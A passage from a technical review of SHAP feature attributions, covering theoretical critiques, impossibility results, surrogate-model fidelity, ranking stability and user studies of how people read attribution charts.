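3. Run KernelSHAP with the shuffled table as both the background data and the cases to explain.
4. Average the absolute values for each feature.

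The analyst does not have to change the SHAP software. The bound becomes d² × (ε + η), where η is the difference between the average from this sample and the average KernelSHAP would approach with unlimited data. The theorem holds even if KernelSHAP's estimates are not close to the true SHAP values. The analyst does not know η exactly and has to rely on earlier work that found KernelSHAP's sampling error to be small.

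The guarantee is about reproducing the model's output, not about whether a model retrained without the feature would be equally accurate. A feature with a small average is safe to drop, but a large average does not necessarily mean that a feature is worth keeping. Q also has a mean absolute SHAP of 0.05 on the shuffled data, although the real cases do not require it.

However, shuffling the columns of a hospital's records produces unrealistic cases, such as pregnant men and toddlers who weigh 80 kilograms, so the averages describe the model's behavior on a population that does not exist. The error in Theorem 11 is also an average over this population. In the four-point example, half of the shuffled cases are realistic, so the error on real cases can be at most twice the overall error. With many strongly correlated features, realistic cases may be a tiny fraction of the shuffled data, and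 the error on real patients could be large even when the overall error is small.

For these reasons, the shuffled averages are more useful as a check before dropping a feature than as a replacement for the ordinary beeswarm plot. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that better methods exist for eliminating features, and offer theirs to people who already use SHAP to do it.

### Credit for an irrelevant feature

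Interventional SHAP always gives zero to a feature that the model ignores, so a nonzero value proves that the output depends on the feature for at least some inputs. But a feature that the model uses somewhere may still have no bearing on the prediction being explained.

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva test SHAP against a logical definition of relevance. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing them at the case's values guarantees that prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature would end the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives the example of a decision tree with four features, each 0 or 1. For the case where all four are 0, the last three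 features form the only minimal sufficient set, so the first feature is irrelevant.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) reviews a series of models in which, contrary to what one would expect, an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero SHAP value and a relevant one gets zero. The smallest is a tree that predicts 1 whenever Feature 1 is 1. When Feature 1 is 0, it predicts 1.5 or −0.5, depending on Feature 2. All four combinations of the two features are equally common. The paper discusses the case in the first row of the table, and the other rows follow from the same formula.

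| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Prediction | SHAP value of Feature 1 | SHAP value of Feature 2 | Relevant features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 and 2 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.75 | 1 and 2 |
| *Mean absolute SHAP* | | | 0.25 | 0.5 | |

In the first row, Feature 1 alone determines the prediction but receives no attribution. Feature 2 receives all of the attribution, even though changing it would not affect the prediction. The features are independent here, so interventional and observational SHAP give the same values.

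Feature 2 gets the credit because learning that it is 1 raises the average prediction from 0.75 to 1.25, an increase that comes from the half of cases where Feature 1 is 0. Crediting Feature 2 correctly describes how the average prediction changes, but it is wrong as an explanation of what this particular prediction depended on.

Averaging removes part of the problem. Both features have a mean absolute SHAP above zero, so a summary plot correctly shows that the model uses both. But the plot ranks Feature 2 first, even though Feature 2 is relevant in only two of the four cases and Feature 1 is relevant in all of them. The ranking therefore cannot be read as a count of how often each feature is relevant. Either order can be justified, since Feature 2 changes the prediction by 2 when it is relevant, and Feature 1 never changes it by more than 1.5.

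In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate and discuss the objection that their first examples were small and artificial. Later examples covered by Létoffé and colleagues include models with continuous features and smoothly changing outputs, so misleading values do not depend on yes-or-no inputs. These examples still prove only that misleading values can occur. Létoffé and colleagues go beyond what the examples prove when they call for reassessing the main conclusions of the many publications that rely on SHAP, because most of those publications are about average behavior and not about what guarantees a single prediction.

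### A repaired score

In *The Explanation Game* (2025), Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé blame the value function, not Shapley's rule. Their fix, from *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), keeps the rule but sets v(S) to 1 if the features in S are sufficient for the prediction and to 0 otherwise. A feature's score is then zero exactly when it is irrelevant. In the first row of the table, Feature 1 scores 1 and Feature 2 scores 0.

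The repaired score discards much information. In the invented model from the first section, which predicts 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 or 0.7, both A ("needs calculation") and B ("long text") are needed to guarantee any of the four predictions exactly, so each feature gets 0.5 for every question. A summary plot of these scores could not show that A has the larger effect, or that both features raise the predicted chance of failure. Analysts can treat predictions within some tolerance of each other as equal, but the scores then depend on the tolerance they choose.

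Computing the repaired score is also hard. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), by a different group, describes such scores as viable candidates for fixing SHAP's theoretical drawbacks, but notes that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classifiers. A score that is zero for every irrelevant feature and nonzero for every relevant one therefore can't be fast to compute in general, unless P equals NP. The software that Létoffé and colleagues describe, nuSHAP, avoids this by checking sufficiency only on a sample of inputs. This makes it about as fast as SHAP, but a set of features that is sufficient on the sample may not be sufficient on other inputs.

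Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features according to nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 data sets. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap ranged from 0.84 for measurements of iris flowers to 0 for images of handwritten digits. They take the low figures as further evidence against SHAP. But Raskutti and colleagues warn against benchmarking importance methods that target different notions of irrelevance, as nuSHAP and SHAP do. The comparison does show that an analyst who needs to know what guarantees a prediction should not use SHAP as a substitute for nuSHAP.

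### What one attribution cannot reveal

Many people read a SHAP value as a guide to what would happen if the feature changed. Researchers studying clinical trials, for example, took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; later published in PNAS) proves that such inferences can be no better than guessing.

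Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties. The first is completeness (called local accuracy in the second section), which means that the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average. The second is linearity, which means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks, have both properties.

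The problem arises even with one feature. Suppose a model uses only age and predicts a 0.30 risk of default for a 40-year-old, when the average prediction is 0.20. By completeness, the SHAP value of age is 0.10. The predicted risk could be rising or falling between 35 and 45, as long as it is 0.30 at 40 and the average prediction stays at 0.20. The SHAP value is 0.10 either way, so the applicant cannot learn from it whether being slightly older would lower the predicted risk.

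The general theorem needs two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously within some range around the explained case, and the background data include some values just outside that range.
- The class of possible models is rich enough that a model's behavior inside the range leaves its behavior outside largely open.

Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption, but linear models do not. For a linear model, the reader can calculate a feature's coefficient from its SHAP value and its difference from the mean. The proof does not strictly cover tree ensembles, because it uses sloping lines and their predictions change in steps, but the example with age works just as well with steps.

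Under these assumptions, take any two behaviors that a reader might want to tell apart, such as "rising" and "falling". The reader can use any rule at all to guess between them, as long as it relies only on the attribution. Then

lowest success rate for models of the first kind + lowest success rate for models of the second kind ≤ 1

A coin flip achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. For any pair of behaviors, the proof constructs two models with the same attribution, one showing the first behavior near the explained case and the other showing the second.

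Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two practical questions. The first, called recourse, is whether a person should increase or decrease a feature to get a better prediction. The second is whether the model is sensitive to a feature it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

The theorem is about the worst case, and SHAP may be more reliable on the models people train than on the ones in the proof. But Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a family of very simple formulas with one randomly chosen coefficient, the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained neural networks on eight standard data sets and found that SHAP performed close to random guessing on both questions in almost every experiment. The results do not cover tree ensembles, the models for which analysts most often draw beeswarm plots.

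*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows, without assuming a rich class of models, that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions if these involve a group of correlated features. It also proves a positive result for attributions to groups of features, which suggests that part of the difficulty comes from assigning one number to each feature.

### Asking the model directly

Anyone who can query the model can answer the applicant's question by entering an age of 41 and checking whether the predicted risk goes down. The question is about predictions near one case, and the query returns those predictions. A SHAP value mixes them with predictions for people very different from the applicant, and the SHAP values for a case must add up to a total that is unrelated to the question.

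Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate how many queries are enough to detect whether a model is sensitive to a feature. If the output never changes faster than L per unit of the feature, then n random queries within a distance δ detect a change of at least ε with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

and never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, a change of 0.01 in the output and a range of 0.05 for the feature, each query has a 40% chance of finding the change, so five queries detect it 92% of the time. KernelSHAP usually needs far more queries than that to explain one case.

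The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features that may have to change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 queries. The analyst also has to know a limit on how quickly the output can change, and no such limit exists for a model that jumps at thresholds, as a tree does. Direct queries still have a clear advantage, because the analyst must first decide which change to ask about.

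### Whether averaging escapes the theorem

The theorem concerns the attribution for a single case, but a summary plot combines hundreds of attributions, which can answer some questions that one cannot. In the model that uses only age, each person's SHAP value is their prediction minus 0.20. A chart of SHAP value against age therefore shows the whole curve, including whether it rises or falls at 40. The results of Bordt and von Luxburg in the third section imply that the same is true of any model that is a sum of separate curves.

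Theorem 6 of Bhattacharjee and colleagues describes another situation in which SHAP values support a conclusion. If a feature's SHAP values are zero throughout the extended distribution, the model does not use the feature there, although a single zero proves nothing. This is compatible with the result of Bilodeau and colleagues, which concerns how the model behaves near one case rather than whether it uses the feature at all.

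The exclusive-or model, in which two features interact, predicts 1 if exactly one of them is "yes". It has the same beeswarm plot as its opposite, even though changing either feature always moves the two models' predictions in opposite directions. Averaging over cases, however many, therefore cannot reveal which way a change would move the prediction. The theorem does not cover this example because the features are not continuous, but the failure is the same.

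Mean absolute SHAP is also a poor measure of sensitivity. Suppose a tree predicts 0.2 below an income threshold and 0.8 above it, with half of the applicants on each side. Income then has a mean absolute SHAP of 0.3, but a small raise changes the prediction only for applicants just below the threshold. Conversely, if a model's output moves up and down rapidly by 0.01 as income rises, income has a tiny mean absolute SHAP even though almost any small change in income changes the prediction.

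*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that they carry nearly the same information. Among equally accurate models, some will rely more on one of two collinear features and some more on the other. A faithful ranking has to reflect which feature each model relies on more, and a complete ranking has to rank one above the other, so the order changes from model to model and the ranking is not stable. The proof takes four lines, and a computer has checked it in the Lean language.

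This is a problem only for readers who want to learn about the data rather than about one particular model. They can rank the features across many equally good models and accept ties, or treat two highly correlated features in neighbouring rows as interchangeable.

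## Experiments in which the answer or the fidelity can be checked

Hall's simulation, described in the first section, allows a direct comparison of the two methods because it applies both to the same boosted model. Before Hall flipped some of the labels at random, a case had the label 1 if

num1 × num4 + |num8| × num9² ≥ 0.42

and 0 otherwise. These four features stood out from the eight noise features in both the surrogate tree and the SHAP summary plot, which ranked them in the order num9, num8, num4, num1.

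The tree also showed an interaction that the plot could not. When num9 is close to zero, the second term of the formula is small, so the product of num1 and num4 mostly decides the label. Accordingly, the tree's predictions depend on num4 and num1 when num9 is between about −0.92 and 1.04. The plot puts these two features in separate rows and does not show that they work together, or for which values of num9.

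The simulation is a weak test, though. Hall gives no fidelity figure for this tree, so readers can't tell how much of the model it reproduces. The expected order of the four features came from a second boosted model trained on labels without the flips, so only the separation of signal from noise is an independent check.

The results for individual cases were less clear than the averages. For the case with the median prediction, TreeSHAP gave the noise feature num2 more credit than num1. Hall suspects that the model overemphasises num2 around that case. If so, the SHAP value accurately describes the model, but the simulation can't confirm this because the known formula describes the data, not what the model learned.

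Hall also tried LIME, which explains one prediction by fitting a small linear formula to the model's output near that case. For a case at the 90th percentile, LIME gave num2 the largest contribution, while TreeSHAP gave it very little. LIME's formula accounted for only 40% of the variance in the nearby predictions, and this low fidelity was already a reason to distrust it.

### A readable model with the wrong features

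Lundberg and colleagues used simulated outcomes to question the common view that simple models are easier to interpret. They kept the real features of their mortality data and replaced the outcomes with risks that depend only on age and body mass index (BMI):

log-odds = 1.265 × age + 0.023 + (1 − p) × (0.388 × BMI − 0.325) + p × (1.714 × BMI² − 1)

Both features are rescaled, with the average BMI at zero. Risk rises with BMI in a straight line when p is 0 and follows a U shape when p is 1, with both very thin and very heavy people at higher risk. Lundberg and colleagues made 11 data sets, with p rising from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They trained gradient-boosted trees and a lasso-penalized logistic regression on each, then added up the absolute SHAP values of all the irrelevant features.

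The boosted trees used only age and BMI in all 11 data sets. The logistic regression started to rely on other features at moderate values of p, and its reliance on them grew as the U became more pronounced. A straight line cannot follow a U, but some of the other features have curved relationships with age and BMI, so the regression could use them to fit the U slightly better, which made it a little more accurate. The regression was more accurate than the trees when the relationship was nearly straight, so the two models were equally accurate at some point between a nearly straight line and a pronounced U. Lundberg and colleagues argue that the trees are preferable even at that point, because they rely on the features that determine the outcome.

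SHAP correctly shows that the regression in this experiment uses the irrelevant features. The mistake would be to treat a readable model as a description of mortality.

The experiment does not include a single decision tree, and its result does not carry over directly. A tree can represent a U-shaped relationship with two splits on BMI, without using other features. But a tree can include unnecessary features for another reason. Suppose the outcome is how many of two independent risk factors a person has, and each is present in half of the population. The data also contain a flag for people with at least one of them. Splitting on either risk factor explains 50% of the variance, while splitting on the flag explains 67%, so a greedy tree puts the flag at the root. The resulting tree is easy to read and predicts every outcome perfectly with four leaves, even though the flag is not in the formula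 that defines the outcome.

### True shares and correlated features

Neither simulation varies how strongly the features are correlated. Zhou, Chen and Hu (2022), in *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees*, tested this with formulas of 6 or 13 features and correlations from 0 to 0.99. They compared mean absolute TreeSHAP values with what they call the true global Shapley values, which use the value function

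v(S) = variance of E[ f(X) | Xₛ ]

This is the amount of variation in the output that someone could predict from the features in S alone. Shapley's rule then divides the total variance among the features. With all values expressed as percentages of the total, the error of a method is

error = Σ (true share − estimated share)² / Σ (true share)²

The table gives the errors for a linear formula with 13 features, three of which have a coefficient of zero. The last column uses the same variance measure with interventional averages, calculated from the formula itself.

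| Correlation | Mean absolute TreeSHAP | Interventional version of the true measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| 0.4 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| 0.9 | 0.151 | 0.160 |
| 0.99 | 0.325 | 0.254 |

The averaged SHAP values have a large error when features are strongly correlated, but much of it comes from a difference between definitions. At a correlation of 0.9, the interventional version has almost the same error, even though it works from the exact formula. The true values are observational, so they give 5.5% and 3.7% of the credit to two features that the formula does not use, because they carry information about features that it does use. TreeSHAP gives each less than 0.1%, which is correct for a reader who wants to know what the formula uses. These two features account for about a third of TreeSHAP's error. The two features with the largest coefficients rank first and second in TreeSHAP,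 but only eighth and ninth in the true values.

Mean absolute SHAP also differs from the true measure when features are uncorrelated, because the true measure squares the effects and so gives large ones more weight. In the invented model from the first section, where A and B are independent, A gets 67% of the total mean absolute SHAP but 79% of the variance. By the formula above, this is an error of 0.04, even though every SHAP value is exact.

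At 0.99, two features with the same coefficient, 1.8, received 6% and 19% of the TreeSHAP total, while the interventional calculation from the formula gave each 14.6%. TreeSHAP explains trees fitted to data, and a tree can use either of two nearly identical features to make the same split. An analyst who saw only the plot would conclude that one feature matters about three times as much as the other.

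Zhou and colleagues' method had errors below 0.001 at every correlation in the linear test. It fits a surrogate tree with a formula in each leaf and estimates how likely a case is to follow each branch, given the known features. The low errors show that the method accurately estimates the observational values it was designed to estimate, but they don't show that analysts should prefer those values.

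On real bicycle rental data, the definitions mattered much less. All the methods Zhou and colleagues tried, including permutation importance, ranked the hour of the day first. Most other features stayed within two places of the same rank, although the working-day feature ranked higher with TreeSHAP than with the new method. They had already removed "feels-like" temperature and season, which largely duplicated other features, and this probably helped the methods agree.

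### SHAP values of a stand-in

Analysts sometimes compute SHAP values for a surrogate because the original model is too slow to query or has no suitable features. The values then describe the surrogate and are informative about the original only if the two models behave alike.

*Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (Saves, Palar and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of Thomas Schelling's simulation of residential segregation. Agents of different types live on a grid, and an agent moves when too many of its neighbours are of other types. The five inputs are the number of types (two to five), the population density, the size of the grid, how far agents can see and how intolerant they are. The researchers recorded whether the agents eventually stopped moving and how mixed or spread out they ended up, a measure called sparsity.

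They ran 200 settings of the inputs five times each, which took about a day and a half. Computing SHAP values for just one setting directly from the simulation would take about 3,000 runs, or more than four days, because the five inputs form 32 subsets and the calculation uses 100 background cases. They therefore trained 16 kinds of surrogate on 50 of the settings, tested them on the other 150, and compared the surrogates' SHAP values.

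The surrogates fell into two groups with different rankings. In one group, which included a Gaussian process and a random forest, intolerance was the main influence on whether agents stopped moving, and density was the main influence on sparsity. The other group, which included a single decision tree, gradient boosting and a nearest-neighbour method, gave more weight to local effects, such as the effect of grid size on sparsity. All the surrogates had learned from the same simulation runs, so the choice of surrogate must have produced the difference. Saves and colleagues conclude that in most cases their explanations describe the surrogate more than the simulation.

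The low fidelity of many surrogates explains part of this. Sparsity averaged about 7.6, while the typical error on new settings ranged from 4.3 for the best surrogate to 11.8 for the worst. The single tree had an error of 8.3 and the random forest 6.9. Most of the second group had errors above 9. Surrogates that made similar predictions also tended to have similar SHAP values, with a correlation of about 0.85 between the two kinds of similarity.

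Saves and colleagues therefore recommend comparing SHAP values across several kinds of accurate surrogate. If the values agree, the result is less likely to be a quirk of one surrogate, although surrogates trained on the same 50 settings can still share a mistake. The researchers calculated confidence intervals by retraining the same kind of surrogate on 100 random subsets of the settings. These intervals show how much the result depends on the choice of settings, but they do not replace the comparison because they leave out differences between kinds of surrogate.

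The same paper also describes a surrogate with much higher fidelity. Trained on 300 designs for a hybrid-electric aircraft, it predicted the fuel consumption of 700 others with a typical error of 1.42%. Even so, charts for four features that together had almost no influence showed rising and falling trends, which Saves and colleagues attribute to the surrogate. High average fidelity mostly makes conclusions about features with large effects more reliable.

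### Checking fidelity before reading the plot

Hemenway and Wolfe (2026), in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, checked fidelity first. They wanted to explain DeBERTa, a neural language model they had trained to score school essays. DeBERTa reads the text directly, so there is no list of features with a SHAP value for each. The study covered three writing tasks, with about 12,700 essays for each. Every essay had one score for content and style (Expression) and another for grammar and mechanics (Conventions). A separate DeBERTa model predicted each score for each task, for a total of six models.

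Hemenway and Wolfe described every essay by 61 measurable features, such as sentence length, vocabulary and the overlap of words between neighbouring sentences. They tried four ways of reproducing DeBERTa's scores from these features. Three condensed the features into a few summary variables and then fitted a linear formula. The fourth was a random forest of 100 trees.

| Surrogate | R² over the six models | Measured on |
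|---|---|---|
| Groups of features chosen from theory | 0.33–0.57 | the essays used for fitting |
| Groups of correlated features | 0.26–0.55 | the essays used for fitting |
| Factor analysis | 0.43–0.86 | the essays used for fitting |
| Random forest | 0.81–0.95 | new essays |

The forest had the highest R² for all six models, although it was the only one tested on new essays. The researchers computed its SHAP values only after making this comparison. If they had started with the theory-based groups because these are the easiest to read, they would have interpreted a surrogate that misses about half of the variation in the scores.

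A measure of cohesion ranked first in all six models. Within each task, the models for Expression and Conventions shared 15 to 18 of their 20 most important features. Hemenway and Wolfe also matched the 15 most important features with the official scoring criteria. Features that matched the criteria accounted for 90–95% of the importance for Expression but only 12–18% for Conventions, because features meant to measure grammar and mechanics ranked low.

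This could mean that DeBERTa mostly ignores grammar when it scores Conventions, but high fidelity does not prove it. The grammar features were crude, and one counted only certain subject-verb agreement errors. If DeBERTa responds to mistakes that none of the 61 features captures, the forest has to reproduce the scores from other features that tend to accompany those mistakes. Hemenway and Wolfe list this as a possible explanation, along with errors in how they matched features to criteria.

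The prominence of cohesion is also ambiguous, because the measure depends partly on the number of sentences and so may partly reflect length. If longer essays are usually more cohesive, an R² of 0.95 on real essays cannot separate the effects of length and cohesion. Editing the essays would be a more direct test. If DeBERTa gives an essay a lower score after sentences are cut without reducing its cohesion, length itself affects the score.

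### How closely a small tree can copy a model

In principle, a single tree can have perfect fidelity to any forest or boosted model. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a method by Vidal and Schiffer that finds the smallest tree with exactly the same output as the ensemble. But even that tree can be too large to read, like the tree with 1,024 leaves in the earlier ten-feature example. The fidelity that matters in practice is that of a tree small enough for a person to follow.

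Hall measured how closely a surrogate tree matched the original model on records of credit card customers in Taiwan. The original model was a boosted ensemble that predicts whether a customer will miss the next payment. A surrogate tree of depth three, which has at most eight leaves, had an average R² of 0.86 over three random parts of the validation data, with hardly any variation between them. This is high for such a small tree, but the typical error was still 0.08, so a customer with a risk of 0.25 under the original model could easily get 0.17 or 0.33 from the tree.

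The model may have been unusually easy to copy, because Hall had forced its predictions to move in only one direction as each feature increased. The most recent repayment status was the most important feature in both the tree and the SHAP summary plot. The credit limit and the latest bill came next in the plot, but the tree's highest-risk leaf combines the most recent repayment status with an older repayment status and an older bill.

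Putting a formula in each leaf can raise fidelity considerably. The surrogate that Zhou and colleagues used for bicycle rentals reproduced 98% of the variance in a boosted model's predictions on test data. Its R² on the true rentals was 0.91, against 0.93 for the boosted model. In their simulation with interactions, a five-level tree of this kind had an R² of 0.99 on test data when the features were almost identical, but only 0.89 when they were independent. Independent features occur in more combinations, so the surrogate has more of the model's behavior to reproduce. Fidelity measured on strongly correlated data may therefore not hold for a population whose features are less correlated.

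A tree's fidelity also depends on the model it copies. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) trained neural networks with increasing numbers of layers on five data sets and fitted small surrogates around individual cases. The R² of ordinary decision trees levelled off or fell once the networks had two or three layers. The paper attributes this to the way a tree divides cases, with straight cuts on one feature at a time, while a deeper network's output changes along smooth curves. Each tree had to copy the network only near one case, which is usually easier than copying it everywhere, as a global surrogate must.

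### Whether the ranking would come out again

A SHAP ranking can change when the analyst retrains the model, explains different cases or draws different background data. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, studied the effect of retraining on the credit card data that Hall used. They trained 100 XGBoost models with identical settings but different random seeds. The models were almost equally accurate, with AUROC between 0.774 and 0.781, so a bank would have had little reason to prefer any one of them. Some features had consistent SHAP ranks across the 100 models, and the consistency varied with the feature's importance.

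Differences between such rankings matter to anyone who treats a ranking as a finding about the data. They also matter to a bank that regularly retrains its model and must give customers consistent reasons for its decisions.

The choice of cases mostly affects features whose averages are close together. Suppose the absolute SHAP values of two features vary independently from case to case, each with a standard deviation s, and their true averages differ by Δ. The difference between the two averages in a test set of n cases is then

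z = Δ / (s √(2/n))

standard errors from zero. If the averages are 0.020 and 0.018 and s is 0.02, a test set of 100 cases puts the two features in the wrong order about 24% of the time. With 1,000 cases, this happens about 1% of the time. If the averages are 0.20 and 0.10 with the same s, 100 cases are more than enough.

An analyst can estimate this kind of variation by resampling the explained cases. Kim and colleagues do this for the linear formula they fit to a model's predictions. They draw many random samples from the explained cases, with replacement, refit the formula to each, and measure how far the coefficients move from the original ones. Their check keeps the features that the original SHAP ranking selected, so it does not test the ranking itself. But an analyst can also recalculate the ranking on each sample, which takes little computation because the SHAP values of the cases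 stay the same.

The choice of background data affects explanations of single predictions more than it affects averages. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) kept two neural networks fixed and explained the same 79 cases five times, drawing 100 new background cases for KernelSHAP each time. Two runs on the same case agreed on the three most important features only 77% of the time. Runs of an observational method with different random seeds agreed 84% of the time. A customer who asked twice for the three main reasons behind a decision could therefore have received two different answers.

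Averaging over many cases removes some of this noise. *Reactivity-Informed Machine Learning for Performance Prediction and Design Space Exploration* (2026), a study of a cement substitute made from slag, computed mean absolute SHAP with 50, 100, 150 and 200 background cases over ten random divisions of the data. The averages and rankings were very similar at every size. But all the backgrounds came from the same data, so the test did not measure the effect of using a background from a different population.

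## Studies of people reading attributions and trees

An explanation can describe a model accurately and still leave readers with wrong beliefs about the model. Researchers measure readers' preference (how much they like an explanation), confidence (how well they think they understand it) and understanding (how well they answer questions with known answers). Preference and confidence are easy to measure with a rating scale, but people can like an explanation and feel sure they understand it while misreading it.

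Forward simulation is a common test of understanding, in which participants see a case's feature values and predict the model's output. For the invented model, the correct answer for a long question that needs calculation is 0.7. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) also describes tests in which participants judge whether the output would rise if a feature increased, or whether the training data contained a systematic error.

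Readers of a small tree can work out its prediction by following the branches. It is harder to test whether SHAP helps people predict a model's output, because anyone who sees a case's SHAP values and the base value can add them up to get the answer. Researchers have to withhold that case's values and check whether people can generalise from other cases.

### Data scientists looking for planted problems

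Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested whether data scientists could use explanations to find problems in data and models. They interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems in their work. They built those problems into an exercise with 1994 US census data, in which a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average, as careless handling of missing values might. This made the predictions jump at age 38.

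Eleven data scientists explored the data and a model with a printed tutorial. Five had SHAP charts of a boosted-tree model. The other six had a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so its charts show the model itself. Each answered questions designed to draw attention to the problems, and the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion.

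| Problem | Participants who noticed it (of 11) |
|---|---|
| A model trained on 1994 data may not work today | 10 |
| Explanations of 20 errors are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
| Missing ages replaced by the average | 4 |
| Two features with the same information | 3 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 |

Participants noticed an average of 2.5 of the six problems. Yet on a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 and that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0. One participant saw the jump at 38 and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Another admitted they didn't fully understand SHAP values but trusted them because the tool was popular.

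Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same data and models. They showed about half of them charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. This group was less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions about the model or the tool, and they considered the model just as ready for use. Across all groups, about two-thirds of participants gave the model a high rating for readiness.

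Survey participants were also asked what the chart axes represented. For the global charts, only 1.9% accurately explained the axis that shows the score (the SHAP value or its GAM equivalent), and another 1.9% were partly accurate. About 48% just repeated the axis title, and another 48% did not understand it, often mistaking the scores for the model's predictions. These figures combine the SHAP and GAM groups, so they do not show that SHAP charts are unusually difficult. But participants with GAM charts answered more of the factual questions correctly, with less mental effort. The two groups also had different models, although the models were about equally accurate.

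People who felt more confident about reading the charts tended to read them more accurately, with a correlation of 0.49. People with more machine learning experience also read them more accurately, and were less willing to put the model into use. Those who were more confident that the explanations were reasonable were more willing to use the model, which is worrying because half of the planted problems went unnoticed by at least eight of the eleven people in the first study.

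### Developers who see four rankings instead of one

Okeson and colleagues studied the averaged rankings that analysts use to summarise SHAP values. They interviewed ten developers with experience of interpretability tools, nine of whom had used SHAP. All ten used averaged attributions somewhere in their work. They used them to get an overall sense of a model, check that the top features matched their expectations, decide which features to examine further and explain the model to colleagues. Some already knew that an average can hide a rare feature with a large effect.

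Seven of the ten participants returned for a second study. After seeing the usual ranking by mean absolute SHAP, they described what a model had learned, how they would explain it to a non-expert and how they would look for errors. They then saw three more rankings, based on the range, the typical range and the frequency in the top three (all defined in the third section), and answered the same questions.

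Four participants had the Adult census income model. Its rankings differed on capital gain and capital loss, which have very large effects for a few people. One participant had listed capital gain among the most influential features because of its average, but after comparing the rankings suspected that outliers had pushed it to third place.

The other three participants, who regularly worked with medical data, studied a model of mortality risk trained on NHANES, a US health survey. Red and white blood cell counts both ranked high by range, but only white blood cell count also ranked high by typical range, which leaves out the most extreme cases. Red blood cell count probably had a large range because of a few outliers, while white blood cell count affected a larger group. Another ranking led a participant to look more closely at diastolic blood pressure and find patients with readings below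 20. Readings that low are hardly realistic, so they were probably missing values or data-entry errors.

Five of the seven participants looked for features on which the rankings disagreed, and three looked for features that ranked high on all of them. Most had initially described the model in terms of a few top features, and the extra rankings made them doubt these simple descriptions. One no longer knew which ranking to trust, and another felt less certain about how important each feature was.

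Okeson and colleagues had hoped for this loss of confidence, and the discoveries about outliers and blood pressure suggest that some of it was justified. But the researchers did not test whether participants' beliefs about the model became more accurate. Everyone also saw the single ranking first, so participants may have lost some confidence simply because they were answering the same questions a second time.

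Participants had a beeswarm plot and a dependence plot for each feature from the start. These plots already showed how each feature's SHAP values were distributed, including the outliers, but they did not prevent overconfidence. One participant said the extra rankings gave similar information to the beeswarm plot but were much easier to read. The study had only seven participants and no group without a beeswarm plot, so it cannot show how much the plot helped. It does suggest that experienced readers may rely on the order of the features even when they can see more detailed information.

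### Predicting a model from its SHAP values

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, used forward simulation to test whether people without technical training could learn how a model behaves from the SHAP values of individual cases. Their model was a random forest that predicted the risk of default from seven features of a loan request. Participants saw a table of 16 requests, with cells shaded red where a feature raised the risk and blue where it lowered it. They could also bring up new requests and enter invented ones to see what the model predicted. The table contained much the same information as a small beeswarm plot, but it kept each case's values together in a row.

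The researchers ran the study with 40 people supervised by a moderator and 107 online participants. Online participants first saw the predictions without explanations and rated their understanding at 4.33 out of 7 on average. The average rose to 4.75 after they explored the SHAP values, then fell to 3.64 after they wrote down how they thought the model worked, took a test and saw their results. In the moderated group, the average fell from 4.60 after participants explored the SHAP values to 3.73 at the end.

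The test had eight questions. Six asked for the predicted risk of a new request, with five ranges to choose from, and two asked which of three requests had the highest or lowest risk. Random guessing would get 1.86 right on average. The moderated group got 2.85 and the online group 2.66, only about one more than chance. Everyone took the test after seeing the SHAP values, so the study doesn't show how much of this gain came from the explanations and how much came from the predictions or what participants already knew about loans.

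Participants did not notice the problem while taking the test. Their average confidence hardly changed in the online group and rose slightly in the moderated group. Online, it fell sharply only when participants saw how many answers they had got wrong. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* gives another example of this mismatch between confidence and accuracy.

This 2023 study tested readers of SHAP and LIME explanations. Of the 20 people who gave feedback, 15 said the first case was harder than the second, but none of those 15 answered the second case's questions correctly.

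### Decision trees put into words

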